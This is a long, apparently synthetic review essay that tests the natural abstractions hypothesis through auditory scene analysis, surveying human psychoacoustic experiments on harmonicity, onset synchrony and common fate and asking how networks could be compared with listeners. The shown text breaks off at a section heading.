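# Do learned representations converge on human perceptual categories? The evidence from auditory scene analysis

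## What is claimed, and how can hearing test it?

When two people talk at once, their voices add together in the air and each ear receives a single pressure wave. Nothing in the wave marks which part came from which speaker, but listeners still hear two people and can usually follow one of them. Psychologists use Albert Bregman's term, auditory scene analysis, for the general ability to work out from one mixed sound wave which sources are present and what each is doing. When the sources are competing voices, the task is usually called the cocktail party problem, a phrase that *A Tutorial on Auditory Attention Identification Methods* traces to Colin Cherry.

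Separating two voices from the wave that reaches the ear has no unique solution. If the wave is x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t), where s₁ and s₂ are the voices, then any waveform can stand in for s₁, because x − s₁ completes the pair. A second of audio sampled 16,000 times gives 16,000 known numbers from which to recover 32,000 unknown ones. *Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis*, a review, makes the more general point that the incoming sound does not fully specify its sources. A listener must also use expectations about what real sources are like.

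Neural networks can now also separate two voices, or pick out the words of one of them, but this doesn't show that they divide sound up as people do. There are decent arguments both ways. A voice produces related frequencies because of how a throat works. Any learner can find that relation, and one that doesn't misses a very good clue. But a network has no evolutionary history and can easily store the last few seconds of sound exactly. It might exploit regularities that people never notice, such as the acoustics of a recording booth, and get the words right without using anything like a "source". Which argument is nearer the truth is an empirical question, and the answer bears on a much broader claim about learners and the world.

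### The natural abstractions hypothesis

The natural abstractions hypothesis holds that the world has low-dimensional summaries which a wide variety of learners will come to use, and that human concepts are largely such summaries. A low-dimensional summary replaces very many numbers with a few. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong; those collected there under *Natural Abstraction* go back at least to August 2020. A favourite example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion so quickly that soon only the energy, the number of particles and the volume help to predict anything about the gas. *The Plan* (Wentworth 2025) argues that this summary depends on the gas rather than on who is studying it, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be limited to the same few numbers.

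The hypothesis combines three claims that could fail separately. The first is that the world can be summarized compactly, the second is that many learners, built differently, find roughly the same summaries, and the third is that everyday human concepts, such as tree or car, are among them. For a voice, this would mean that a few numbers (how fast the vocal folds vibrate, when the sound began) carry much of what a distant listener can use about the moving air in the speaker's throat. It would also mean that networks come to track those numbers and that the human experience of "one voice" depends on them. The first two claims could hold while the third fails, if networks agreed on summaries that no person uses.

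*Natural Abstractions* (Erik, Leon and Lawrence, 2023), a review of Wentworth's agenda, makes the claim about learners more precise in two ways that matter for hearing. First, learners may share a stock of abstractions while each uses only part of it, so a network that lacks some human category may not have replaced it with a different one. Second, the stock has to be roughly discrete. In the review's example, a system could track a rotating gear's speed, its temperature, or any weighted blend of the two, and if every blend served equally well, there would be no particular abstraction for learners to agree on. The acoustic counterpart would be a network that sorted sounds by some arbitrary mixture of pitch and loudness. The review also separates the claim that learners agree from Wentworth's formal account of the summaries, which treats them as information that one can recover from many separate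 parts of a system.

Erik and colleagues found that the evidence is mixed on whether networks learn similar representations. Image networks often develop similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But researchers have also found features that appear in only one network, and in one set of experiments, networks with the same architecture developed different representations even when trained on the same data in the same order.

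A closely related hypothesis comes from academic machine learning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different data and different training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that representations learned from images, texts or other measurements come to resemble one another because the same world produces all of these. To measure the resemblance between two networks, they find each item's k nearest neighbours in each network and average the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. They expect this score to rise with scale, partly because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and partly because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. They also note that learners with different sensors may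 never converge completely, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. This limit applies directly to hearing. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim, finding that agreement about which items are neighbours survives statistical correction, while most of the apparent large-scale convergence does not.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, care about this question because what people want is described in human concepts. If human values were themselves natural abstractions, an advanced system would already contain them in simple form, and alignment would only require pointing the system at the right internal concept. Erik and colleagues call this the especially fortunate case. Even if human values are not natural abstractions, shared everyday concepts would make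 networks much easier to interpret. If those concepts are not shared either, researchers may have to work deliberately to make systems use them. Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction good enough to search an AI's internal concepts for a suitable target. Wentworth also has the more general aim of recognising agency in systems as different as bacteria and financial markets, discussed in a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 15).

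Wentworth describes two ways to make progress. One starts from physical systems and looks for properties that make certain summaries uniquely suitable. The other starts from minds, training several networks on real-world data and looking inside them to see whether they converge. Hearing allows both, since the physics of sound sources is well understood and the networks exist. It also offers decades of measurements of how people respond to the same sounds, which neither approach provides by itself.

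### Sound, ears and networks

Some acoustics is necessary to make use of those measurements. During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close at a nearly steady rate, perhaps 100 times a second. That repetition rate is the fundamental frequency, or F0, and listeners usually hear it as the pitch of the voice. Any perfectly periodic sound equals a sum of pure tones at whole-number multiples of its F0:

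x(t) = a₁ cos(2πF0t + φ₁) + a₂ cos(2π·2F0t + φ₂) + a₃ cos(2π·3F0t + φ₃) + …

Each frequency component is called a partial and has its own strength a and starting phase φ. Partials have harmonicity when their frequencies are whole-number multiples of the same F0.

If a second voice joins in with an F0 of 125 Hz (hertz, or cycles per second), the components up to 500 Hz are partials at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 Hz from the first voice and at 125, 250, 375 and 500 Hz from the second. Dividing each frequency by the two F0s shows which voice it came from, except at 500 Hz, where both voices have a partial. Real speech is harder to sort because F0 glides up and down, and a sound like "s" has no F0. Still, harmonicity is a good example of a grouping cue, a relation between sound components that leads a listener to assign them to one source. Two others are onset synchrony, when components begin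 at nearly the same moment, and common fate, when their frequency or loudness changes together.

The spacing of the partials determines the pitch, while their relative strengths, and how these change over time, determine which vowel or consonant a listener hears. The two are largely independent, so experimenters can change one and keep the other. In *Inharmonic speech reveals the role of harmonicity in the cocktail party problem*, Popham, Boebinger and colleagues (2018) made "inharmonic speech" by shifting the partials off the whole-number multiples of F0 while preserving the overall pattern of strengths, which removes the harmonic relation but keeps the words intelligible.

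The inner ear begins the sorting. Each place along the basilar membrane, which runs inside the coiled tube of the cochlea, responds best to its own narrow range of frequencies. As *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis* points out, this makes hearing quite unlike vision. The retina maps a scene by location, but the ear maps it by frequency, so the brain has to work out where sounds come from using differences between the ears and other indirect clues. Sounds from sources metres apart can stimulate the same stretch of membrane.

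Engineers imitate the cochlea with a bank of filters, each of which passes one band of frequencies. The bands get wider towards high frequencies, so a voice's low partials tend to fall into separate filters while several of its high partials share one. A cochleagram is a time-by-frequency picture of a sound, made by measuring the strength of each filter's output over time and compressing the range between faint and loud. A steady vowel appears as a stack of horizontal stripes, and two simultaneous vowels appear as two overlapping stacks.

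Such a picture usually leaves out the fine timing of the wave, which the auditory nerve preserves to better than a millisecond. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, trained networks on everyday hearing tasks with a simulated cochlea as input, and found that precise nerve timing made the networks locate sounds and perceive speech more like humans do. So when a network and a listener disagree, the cause may lie mostly in how the network's input represents sound rather than in what the network learned.

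A network passes its input, either a cochleagram or the raw waveform, through a series of stages. Each stage is a layer or block that combines the numbers from the previous stage into a new set, called its activity. Stages near the input are early, and those near the output are late, or deep. The combinations are random before training. Training gradually adjusts them to reduce a score that measures the network's error, and the choice of score is the training objective. A separation network is trained to turn a mixture into the waveforms of its sources, so its score measures how far its output is from the true separate recordings. A recognition network is trained to name what is in a sound, such as a word, and never outputs the sources. Other networks are trained without labels to fill in a hidden stretch of sound from the sound around it. These differences are useful for testing the hypothesis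 because a separation network almost has to assign energy to sources in some way, while a recognition network does not. If a recognition network groups partials anyway, the grouping must have helped with its task.

### Four grades of convergence

The claim that a network has the same categories as people can mean several things. Convergence here means agreement between two learners, and it matters in what respect they agree. An example is the category "partials that belong to one voice", for which harmonicity is the cue.

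The weakest grade is agreement in available information. Researchers record a stage's activity for many sounds, then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that activity alone whether two partials share an F0. If the probe succeeds on new sounds, the stage carries the information. Success by itself shows little, because the raw waveform also contains all the information about the partials, and a powerful enough classifier could extract it. Success becomes meaningful when the probe is very simple and does better on the trained network than on the cochleagram, or on the same network before training. Failure would be more informative. If no reasonable probe could recover the harmonic relations from any stage of a competent network, that network would probably be separating voices in some other way.

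Behaviour is a stricter test, provided that the comparison includes mistakes, because two systems that transcribe every word correctly may have nothing in common except being right. Stronger evidence would be that both find the same conditions easy or hard and are subject to the same illusions. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2026) provides a comparison of this kind, using a network that learned to recognise the words of one indicated talker in binaural recordings of several sources. Nobody trained the network to imitate people, yet its performance resembled theirs over a range of realistic conditions. A network that did well on mixtures that defeat listeners, or failed on ones they find easy, would count against agreement in behaviour. Even a perfect match in behaviour would not establish that the internal representations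 are alike, which is what the hypothesis claims, because two programs can produce identical outputs in quite different ways.

Convergence can also be tested by finding which sounds a learner treats as the same. Any category groups sounds that differ in some way; a vowel, for example, remains the same vowel at two different pitches. In a network, if two physically different sounds produce the same activity at some stage, no later stage can tell them apart. Researchers can therefore start from noise and adjust it until it produces the same activity at a chosen stage as a recording of a word. They then play the result, called a model metamer, to people. If listeners hear the word, they and the network are discarding similar information. If they hear a hiss, the network's category includes sounds that the human one excludes. The behavioural comparison can miss such differences because it uses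 natural recordings, and two learners could agree on all of these while disagreeing on nearly all other possible sounds.

Taken literally, the hypothesis requires internal use, meaning that the category must causally affect what the network does. If a probe has found the pattern of activity that goes with "same F0", an experimenter can alter that pattern, leave the rest of the stage alone, and see whether the network now assigns the partials to the other voice. If it does, the network was using the category. If erasing the pattern leaves separation unchanged, the information was a by-product, however easily the probe could read it. Internal use is also the hardest grade to compare with people, because researchers can't edit a single variable in a listener's brain and mostly have to manipulate the sound and infer the rest.

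These grades don't form a strict order. A network might use harmonicity internally and still behave unlike a listener, because it splits off a partial at much smaller mistunings. Whether that counts as convergence with a different boundary or as no convergence depends on the size of the difference, which is one reason to prefer a sense of convergence that allows for differences of degree.

### Why hearing, and where the test is weak

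A debate about whether a network shares the human concept of a tree soon turns into one about what that concept is. But in hearing, an experimenter can shift one partial of a sound by a few hertz, or delay it by a few milliseconds, and record the point at which listeners begin to hear two sounds. The experimenter can then give the same audio file to a network.

People also don't learn these categories from labels. Nobody tells a child that 200 Hz and 300 Hz go together, and most people have no words for such groupings. Agreement among listeners therefore can't be a convention of vocabulary, as it might be for "furniture". The labels that networks receive also don't describe how partials group; they identify words, talkers or kinds of sound. If a network ends up grouping partials by harmonicity, the grouping came from the sounds and the task.

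Illusions separate what people hear from the physically correct answer, which few other domains can do. A single loudspeaker cone can sound like a whole band, and several organ pipes tuned to a chord can fuse into one tone. McWalter and McDermott (2019), in *Illusory sound texture reveals multi-second statistical completion in auditory scene analysis*, found that when another sound interrupts a background sound, listeners vividly hear the background continue for as long as several seconds, although it is not there. Cusimano, Hewitt and McDermott (2024), in *Listening with generative models*, treat perception as inference about the sources that produced a sound. On their account, classic illusions occur when the listener settles on a plausible cause but the artificial stimulus has a different one. If a network trained only on correct answers makes the same mistakes as people, correctness cannot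 explain the match. Shared assumptions about how sounds normally arise would explain it better, and that is close to what the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts.

Hearing is also an easy case, because sound sources are physical things with simple regularities and animals have needed to tell them apart for a very long time. Convergence here would therefore not show that learners also converge on concepts such as justice or humour, though divergence would be strong evidence against the broader claim.

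The most serious weakness is that people shape the networks being tested. Researchers often train them on human speech, which people produce for human ears, and on word labels, which are already human categories. Often the input also imitates the output of a human cochlea. Any agreement with human perception may therefore come from these human influences and reveal little about the world. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues more generally that when two systems share abstractions, this is almost always because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints or goals. A milder rival, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), compares shared abstractions to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which are real but depend on similar pressures.

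A commenter on the critical essay agrees that learners need mostly the same environment, but argues that they don't need the same senses, goals or constraints. People, for example, came to use the concept of radio waves without being able to see them. The commenter adds that the hypothesis would be false if systems with fairly general abilities failed to converge when their goals or constraints differed. For hearing, the valuable comparisons are therefore those that vary what people supplied, whether that is the speech, the labels or the artificial ear. If a network trained to name English words from an imitation cochlea groups partials like an English speaker, that is weak evidence of convergence. The same grouping would be much stronger evidence in a network trained without labels on engines, rain and birdsong.

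## Which sounds do human listeners group together?

Psychologists have spent decades measuring when people stop hearing one sound and start hearing two, mostly by playing synthetic tones to a few practised listeners and changing one cue at a time. The measurements are precise, but the boundary depends on the question the experimenter asks. One physically reliable relation between partials also seems to have almost no effect on listeners.

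Bregman's framework divides grouping into two parts. Simultaneous grouping sorts the components present at one moment, such as the partials of two overlapping vowels. Sequential grouping links sounds across time, such as the notes of a tune. It produces a stream, which is a sequence of sounds heard as coming from one source. Harmonicity, onset synchrony and common fate matter mainly for simultaneous grouping.

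### Harmonicity

The standard experiment mistunes one partial of a harmonic tone. In *Thresholds for hearing mistuned partials as separate tones in harmonic complexes*, Moore, Glasberg and Peters (1986) built tones from the first 10 or 12 partials, all equally strong, of a fundamental frequency of 100, 200 or 400 Hz. On half the trials the partials were exactly harmonic, and on the other half one was too high or too low. Listeners reported hearing either a single sound with one pitch, or a complex tone plus a pure tone that did not belong to it.

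After each block of eight trials, the experimenters made the mistuning 1.4 times smaller if the listener had told the two kinds of tone apart, and 1.4 times larger if not. This procedure converges on the smallest mistuning that the listener can use to tell them apart. The threshold is the mistuning at which d′ is 1, where d′ compares how often listeners report two sounds when a partial is mistuned and when none is. A d′ of 0 means the listener is guessing, 1 corresponds to about 69% correct reports and 31% false alarms, and 3 is nearly perfect.

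Only four people took part, and three of them wrote the paper. For most tones, their thresholds were between 1% and 3% of the partial's own frequency. The table gives averages for three of the four, for tones with an F0 of 200 Hz that lasted about 0.4 seconds. Its last column comes from an earlier experiment, in which those three people could use any clue that something was wrong.

| Partial | Frequency in tune | Mistuning needed to hear a separate tone | The same in hertz | Mistuning needed to notice any difference |
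|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 Hz | 1.7% | 3.4 Hz | 1.2% |
| 2 | 400 Hz | 1.7% | 6.8 Hz | 1.3% |
| 3 | 600 Hz | 1.3% | 7.8 Hz | 1.0% |
| 4 | 800 Hz | 1.8% | 14.4 Hz | 0.94% |
| 5 | 1,000 Hz | 2.0% | 20 Hz | 0.89% |
| 6 | 1,200 Hz | 2.1% | 25.2 Hz | 0.29% |

These shifts are small compared with the difference of about 6% between neighbouring piano keys. They stay roughly constant as percentages while growing more than sevenfold in hertz, as expected if the ear judges frequency ratios. The last column shows why the wording of the task matters. A mistuned high partial interferes with the neighbours that share its cochlear filter and makes the sound flutter or turn rough. Listeners notice this at a mistuning of 0.29%, well below the mistuning at which they hear two sounds. A network that detects a 0.29% mistuning may therefore be detecting the roughness without representing separate sources.

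The thresholds were also three to five times higher for tones of 50 milliseconds than for tones of 1.6 seconds. Moore and colleagues suggest that two cues compete. The partials all start and stop together, which leads listeners to group them, and in a very short tone the starts and stops make up most of what listeners hear. In a long steady tone, that cue weakens and the mistuning has more influence. If so, no single number describes human sensitivity to harmonicity, even for one listener and one partial.

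The mistuning at which a partial leaves the group also depends on what is measured. A partial that is 2% out of tune, which most of these listeners heard as a separate tone, still affects the pitch of the complex tone. This conflicts with the "harmonic sieve" that theorists had imagined, which has holes at the multiples of F0 and either lets a partial through or blocks it. Roberts and Bregman (1991) give a limit of 1.3–2.1% for hearing a low partial on its own, and 3–4% before it stops making its full contribution to the pitch. For vowels, Darwin and Sandell (1994), in *Effect of coherent frequency modulation on grouping the harmonics of a vowel*, cite a mistuning of about 8% before a partial contributes less to which vowel a listener hears.

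Moore and colleagues prefer a graded account, in which a partial contributes less to the pitch as it becomes easier to hear separately. This fits the data better than a sieve with a sharp cutoff, and it means that whether a partial belongs to a voice is partly a matter of degree. It also means that a network's boundary can match people's at either 2% or 8%, depending on whether the network's task resembles counting sounds or identifying vowels.

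Most people are probably less sensitive to mistuning than the 1986 listeners. Azar, Whittom and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of fundamental frequency removal on mistuned harmonic separation thresholds*, asked 24 adults with little or no musical training to turn a dial that raised the second partial until they heard two distinct sounds. The average setting was 5.9% for an F0 of 125 Hz, 4.1% for 200 Hz and 1.7% for 440 Hz. Moore and colleagues had also found higher thresholds for the lowest partials of low tones, but their figure for the second partial at 200 Hz was only 1.7%. Differences in practice may explain part of the gap. The method may too, because the dial only turned upwards and people could easily overshoot their threshold. Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory scene analysis in music*, report a tolerance of 4% from the 1986 experiment, but that is closer to the limit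 for pitch than to the separation threshold the experiment measured.

Removing the lowest partial, the one at F0, made mistuning slightly easier to hear, though Azar and colleagues had expected the opposite. Their design doesn't show why, since removing that partial also leaves the second one with no neighbour below it, but listeners evidently don't need a component at F0 to judge whether the others are in tune.

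The result for these simple tones might not carry over to speech, where many other cues mark the partials as one voice, so Popham and colleagues mistuned the third partial of spoken sentences. Listeners heard a faint whistle alongside the talker, and the threshold was near 2% for both speech and tones. That figure is relative to F0, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. When every partial was in tune, listeners still sometimes reported two sounds, but less often with speech than with tones. Popham and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of hearing harmonic voices creates a strong expectation that the frequencies in speech belong together.

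Their main experiments used inharmonic speech, which mistunes every partial at once. Partial n has the frequency

fₙ = n·F0 + Jₙ·F0

where Jₙ is a random number that stays fixed for that partial throughout the utterance. In the mildest condition Jₙ lay between −0.1 and +0.1, and in the most extreme between −0.5 and +0.5. Suppose that F0 is 100 Hz and the first five values are 0.25, −0.30, 0.10, −0.20 and 0.30. Partials that belong at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 Hz then move to 125, 170, 310, 380 and 530 Hz. If the talker's pitch rises until F0 is 120 Hz, they move to 150, 204, 372, 456 and 636 Hz. Each has risen by 20%, so they still glide together, and they still start and stop together. The manipulation removes harmonicity and leaves the other cues in place.

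Large shifts can bring two neighbouring partials so close in frequency that they beat, producing a slow flutter in loudness that could make the words harder to understand whether or not grouping failed. To prevent this, Popham and colleagues kept all partials at least 30 Hz apart. They then generated 10,000 shift patterns for each condition and used the least periodic ones.

Twenty-nine people typed the words they heard. For one talker, inharmonicity had no statistically significant effect. For two talkers of the same sex speaking at once, intelligibility fell as the shifts grew to ±0.3 and then levelled off, and overall the inharmonic mixtures were about 20% less intelligible. Steady background noise made harmonic and inharmonic speech equally harder to understand, while babble made from 20 voices harmed inharmonic speech more. Inharmonicity therefore did damage when listeners could confuse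 other voices with the target, as expected if harmonicity helps with grouping and not with hearing words in general. Inharmonic speech also led to more reports of words from the wrong talker when 15 people had to follow one of two sentences.

The 20% loss was smaller than Popham and colleagues had expected, because they had imagined that a mixture of inharmonic voices would break up into separate tones. The loss was much larger when they replaced the partials with breath-like noise to imitate whispering. Even for words that were equally clear in quiet, listeners got one of the two words right on only about one trial in five. Griffith and colleagues tested new listeners and also found a modest loss for inharmonic speech and a large one for whispered speech. Both losses appeared only when a second talker was present. So when people talk at once, having separate partials may matter more than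 having them at harmonic frequencies. Harmonicity is one of several overlapping cues, and a network could separate voices fairly well without it.

### Onset synchrony

A single event, such as a hammer hitting a string, usually produces many frequency components at once. Cusimano and colleagues explain that common onset is a cue for grouping because components that begin together are more likely to have one cause than several. The experiments that established its importance for speech tested grouping indirectly, by asking listeners which vowel they heard rather than how many sounds. According to McAdams (1989), Bregman had proposed that qualities such as a vowel's timbre emerge only once the right components have fused. If so, the vowel a listener reports shows which components were grouped to form it.

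Darwin and Sutherland (1984), in *Grouping frequency components of vowels*, used the vowels /I/ and /e/, roughly those of "bit" and "bet". The two differ in their first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which strengthens nearby partials. Listeners must estimate the formant from the relative strengths of those partials. The experiment's seven vowels each lasted 56 milliseconds and had an F0 of 125 Hz, and their first formants ran in equal steps from 375 to 500 Hz. Those near 375 Hz sounded like /I/ and those near 500 Hz like /e/, with a boundary in between.

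Darwin and Sutherland then added a 500 Hz tone to each vowel, matching the fourth partial of its 125 Hz fundamental. The tone was in phase with that partial and had twice its amplitude, so the total amplitude tripled, an increase of 9.5 decibels. A stronger fourth partial makes the formant seem higher. When the tone started and stopped with the vowel, the six listeners therefore heard /e/ earlier in the series, and the boundary moved to a lower formant value.

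When the tone began 32 milliseconds before the vowel, the boundary returned to a point statistically indistinguishable from its original one. A lead of 240 milliseconds had much the same effect. During the 56 milliseconds of the vowel itself, the sound was identical to the synchronous version. Listeners heard the same waveform as different vowels depending on what came just before it, because when the tone started early they attributed the extra energy at 500 Hz to something other than the vowel.

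Neural adaptation could also explain why a tone that starts before a vowel has less influence on it. Nerve fibres respond less to a tone that has been sounding for a while, so the response to the early tone may have been weaker by the time the vowel began. In one of two tests of this explanation, Darwin and Sutherland started the tone with the vowel and ended it late, so the fibres could not adapt to the tone beforehand. Tones that ended 32 milliseconds late lost some of their influence on the vowel, and those that ended 240 milliseconds late lost essentially all of it.

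The other test added a 1,000 Hz tone that started with the early 500 Hz tone and stopped just as the vowel began. A tone an octave away should not affect adaptation in the nerve fibres tuned to 500 Hz. But listeners could group it with the early part of the 500 Hz tone, and then hear the rest of that tone as part of the vowel. With 12 new listeners, the boundary moved about a third of the way back towards its position for a synchronous tone. The added tone had no effect when the 500 Hz tone did not start early. Adaptation may still account for part of the original effect, but it cannot explain the effect of the added tone.

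Starting together is neither necessary nor sufficient for sounds to be grouped. In running speech the formants move, strengthening one partial after another, so partials of a single voice become audible at different moments. Darwin and Sutherland point out that if people grouped only what started together, they would find most speech unintelligible. In their pilot work, a partial that was boosted far enough stood out as an extra tone even though it started with the rest. They suspected that this limit reflects what listeners know about speech rather than a rule for all sounds. Musical sounds can also fuse without starting at exactly the same time. Siedenburg and colleagues put the tolerance at a few tens of milliseconds, enough for the thud of a piano hammer and the ring of its string to fuse into one note, and add that sounds with gradual onsets fuse more readily than sounds with sharp ones.

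### Common fate: loudness

Components of one source often get louder and softer together. The classic evidence that listeners use this cue is comodulation masking release, in which adding more of a distracting sound makes a faint tone easier to hear. *The role of temporal coherence and temporal predictability* (Sollini, Poole and colleagues, 2022) reports a recent example with 19 listeners. The distracting sound was a 1,000 Hz tone that pulsed 20 times a second, and the target was a 25-millisecond tone at the same frequency, placed in the dip between two pulses. Listeners heard three versions of the distracting sound and picked the one that contained the target.

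In half the conditions the experimenters added four more pulsing tones, at 250, 500, 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. With these tones, listeners could hear targets that were on average 3.7 decibels fainter, which would not happen if they attended only to the filter around 1,000 Hz. The usual explanation is that the pulsing tones fuse into one sound because they rise and fall together, and the target stands out as the part that does not fit. The standard deviation of the benefit was 7.7 decibels, about twice the average, so in many cases the extra tones must have done nothing or made the target harder to hear. Listeners gained more, 9.4 decibels, when the pulses in the half-second before the target came at even rather than irregular intervals.

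Shihab Shamma and colleagues turned common fate into a general account of grouping, called temporal coherence theory. It says that components form a stream when their activity rises and falls together over time, whatever their frequencies. In outline, the calculation takes the strength of every cochlear channel over time, keeps only fluctuations near some rate r, and multiplies the channels in pairs:

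C_ij(r) = sum over time of y_i(t)·y_j(t)

Here y_i(t) is the filtered activity in channel i. The sum is large when channels i and j fluctuate in step, near zero when they are unrelated, and negative when one is active while the other is quiet. Sets of channels whose pairwise sums are large belong to the same stream. The same rule covers both simultaneous and sequential grouping. Experiments confirmed the theory's prediction that two tones repeating in synchrony sound like one stream, however far apart they are in frequency. An older account, in which tones separate whenever they excite different populations of neurons, predicts two streams.

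Teki, Chait and colleagues (2013), in *Segregation of complex acoustic scenes based on temporal coherence*, designed a sound whose grouping the older account cannot explain. It consists of 40 chords in rapid succession, each lasting 50 milliseconds and made of tones at random frequencies. Partway through, a few frequencies (the "figure") repeat for several chords in a row while the rest (the "ground") keep changing. The figure and ground overlap in frequency, the figure's frequencies differ on every trial, and the number of tones stays the same when it appears, so listeners cannot detect it from any single channel or from a change in overall loudness. They have to notice that several channels follow the same pattern over time.

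People detect these figures surprisingly well. Nine listeners with little practice detected 93% of the most conspicuous ones, even though no figure lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Performance rose with the number of repeating tones and the number of repeats. Halving each chord to 25 milliseconds made no significant difference, which suggests that detection depends on the number of repeats rather than the time they take. Listeners could in principle detect a figure just by noticing that something in the sound had changed, so Teki and colleagues also asked which of three sounds contained a different figure from the other two. Listeners were near chance for figures of 200 milliseconds (d′ = 0.31), good at 400 (1.75) and almost perfect at 600 (2.93). By 600 milliseconds, they seem to have heard the repeated tones as an object with a recognisable character.

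A model built on the pairwise products above reproduced the way performance rose with the size and length of the figure. But the evidence for common fate is weaker than it looks, because the figure's tones repeat as well as coincide, and repetition is also a grouping cue. A variation without exact repetition reduces this worry. When every tone of the figure rose in frequency from chord to chord, listeners still detected 97% of the best figures with a shallow rise and 83% with a steep one. Harmonicity can't explain the grouping either, because the experimenters chose the figure's frequencies at random.

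*Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis* raises a different difficulty. People can separate two interleaved melodies with no cue other than knowing the tunes, and it is hard to see how a running correlation between channels would store anything as long as a melody.

### Common fate: frequency

When a singer's pitch wavers, every partial rises and falls at the same time and by the same percentage. Physically, coherent movement in frequency is as good a sign of a common source as coherent movement in loudness, so one would expect people to use it. McAdams (1984) seemed to show that they do. Carlyon (1991) describes the experiment in *Discriminating between coherent and incoherent frequency modulation of complex tones*. Listeners heard pairs of complex tones, one with all its partials wavering together and one with a single partial wavering independently. They reliably picked the tone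 with the independent partial as the one that contained more sources.

Carlyon pointed out that McAdams's listeners may have heard mistuning and paid no attention to the partials' movement. For example, partials at 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 Hz are the third, fourth and fifth harmonics of 500 Hz. If each wavers by 2.5% and the middle one moves in the opposite direction from the others, the outer two will at some point reach 1,537.5 and 2,562.5 Hz. These frequencies fit an F0 of 512.5 Hz, whose fourth harmonic would be at 2,050 Hz. But the middle partial is then at 1,950 Hz, about 5% too low, which is well above the mistuning thresholds of 1–3%.

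To separate the two, Carlyon used inharmonic tones, so that moving one partial independently could not put it out of tune. Three listeners, including Carlyon, heard three sounds in each trial. In the first sound and one of the others, the partials wavered together five times a second. The listener had to pick the sound in which one partial lagged behind. With the harmonic tone above, performance rose steadily with the lag and reached a d′ of 2 to 3 when the middle partial moved exactly opposite to the others. With inharmonic partials at 1,600 and 2,300 Hz, performance never rose reliably above chance. Listeners could easily hear each partial moving, but could not reliably tell whether the two moved together or in opposite directions.

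Several further results also suggest that listeners relied on mistuning. Shifting the middle partial of the harmonic tone by 50 or 100 Hz before the wavering began made the task progressively harder. A steady mistuning was usually at least as easy to detect as the greatest momentary mistuning produced by incoherent movement. With longer sounds and slower wavering, listeners sometimes succeeded with the 1,600 and 2,300 Hz pair, but these frequencies pass through an exact 2 to 3 ratio when they move in opposite directions. Carlyon added more components to check whether this ratio explained their success. Components that formed a harmonic series with the 2,300 Hz component improved performance, while those that did not made it worse. If listeners could compare the direction of movement across frequencies, adding components that moved together should not have worsened performance.

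Experiments with vowels give the same result as those with tones. Carlyon's review includes one in which making only a vowel's 500 Hz partial waver in frequency did not change which vowel listeners reported, although mistuning a partial does. In another, McAdams found that a vowel stood out more among other vowels when it wavered than when it was steady, but it made no difference whether the others wavered with it or separately. Musicians are sure that vibrato helps a soloist stand out, and Siedenburg and colleagues still list coherent frequency movement as an important grouping cue for that reason. But McAdams's result suggests that a voice could stand out simply because its frequency moves.

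Some experiments have found small benefits of coherent movement, and Popham and colleagues treat its role in natural speech as an open question. People seem to use this cue very little, if at all.

People seem to ignore a physically informative cue here, which makes this case as useful as an illusion for testing the natural abstractions hypothesis. A network that used the cue would track the world correctly but disagree with listeners, while one that also ignored it would share a human peculiarity.

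The hypothesis doesn't make a clear prediction here, though. If partials always sit at n·F0, they must all move together when F0 moves, so a learner that tracks F0 has already captured their joint movement. Coherent movement adds information only for inharmonic sounds that glide, and these are rare outside laboratories. On this reading, people track F0 and ignore coherent movement because it is redundant, as the hypothesis would predict. The less favourable reading is that evolution or development happened to make people sensitive to some cues and not others. Testing networks on inharmonic tones whose partials move together or separately could distinguish the two readings. The networks would be trained on natural sounds, where the cue is redundant, and ideally also on artificial sounds where it is not.

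### When cues disagree

The cues usually agree in nature, so experimenters have to set them against each other to find their relative weight. Darwin and Sutherland's early tone did this: it was perfectly in tune with the vowel, but listeners did not group the two together. McDermott Lab's *Simultaneous grouping (Figure 6)*, a page of sound examples, pairs it with another case, the cancelled harmonic, in which a harmonic tone sounds continuously while one of its partials switches off and on. The partial stays in tune throughout, but listeners hear it as a separate pure tone.

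Hartmann and Goupell (2006), in *Enhancing and unmasking the harmonics of a complex tone*, measured how far up the harmonic series listeners can hear out a partial that switches on and off. Their tone had an F0 of about 200 Hz and 30 equal partials, one of which alternated between on and off over seven 1.3-second intervals, ending on. Listeners then adjusted a pure tone until it matched the pitch of whatever had stood out. Three listeners made five matches for each partial, and all but one of the matches for the first 12 partials were closer to the correct partial than to any other. Four listeners who could try different phase relations between the partials made correct matches up to about the 20th. Without switching, people can usually hear out only the first five to seven partials.

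During the final interval the sound is an ordinary, complete harmonic tone. Someone who heard only this interval would hear a single note, but listeners who have heard the switching often keep hearing two sounds, sometimes for a surprisingly long time. Bregman explains such effects by the "old-plus-new" heuristic, in which listeners continue the groups they have already formed and treat whatever is left over as something new. The auditory nerve may also contribute, because it responds more strongly to a partial that has just come on than to neighbours that have been sounding for seconds. In either case, grouping depends on recent history, so a network that analyses each short slice of sound separately could not reproduce this effect.

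Timing outweighs harmonicity in both of these conflicts. Turgeon, Bregman and Roberts (2005) found a similar ranking in experiments on fusion, which depended mainly on how far apart the components started and how much they overlapped in time. Harmonic relations had some influence, and differences in location mattered only in the extreme case where each ear received different sounds. The ranking is specific to the amounts tested, since a 20% mistuning would presumably outweigh a one-millisecond lag. Still, a ranking is harder for a network to match than a list of cues, because two systems might both use onset and harmonicity but sort the same mixture differently if they weight them differently.

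### Grouping over time

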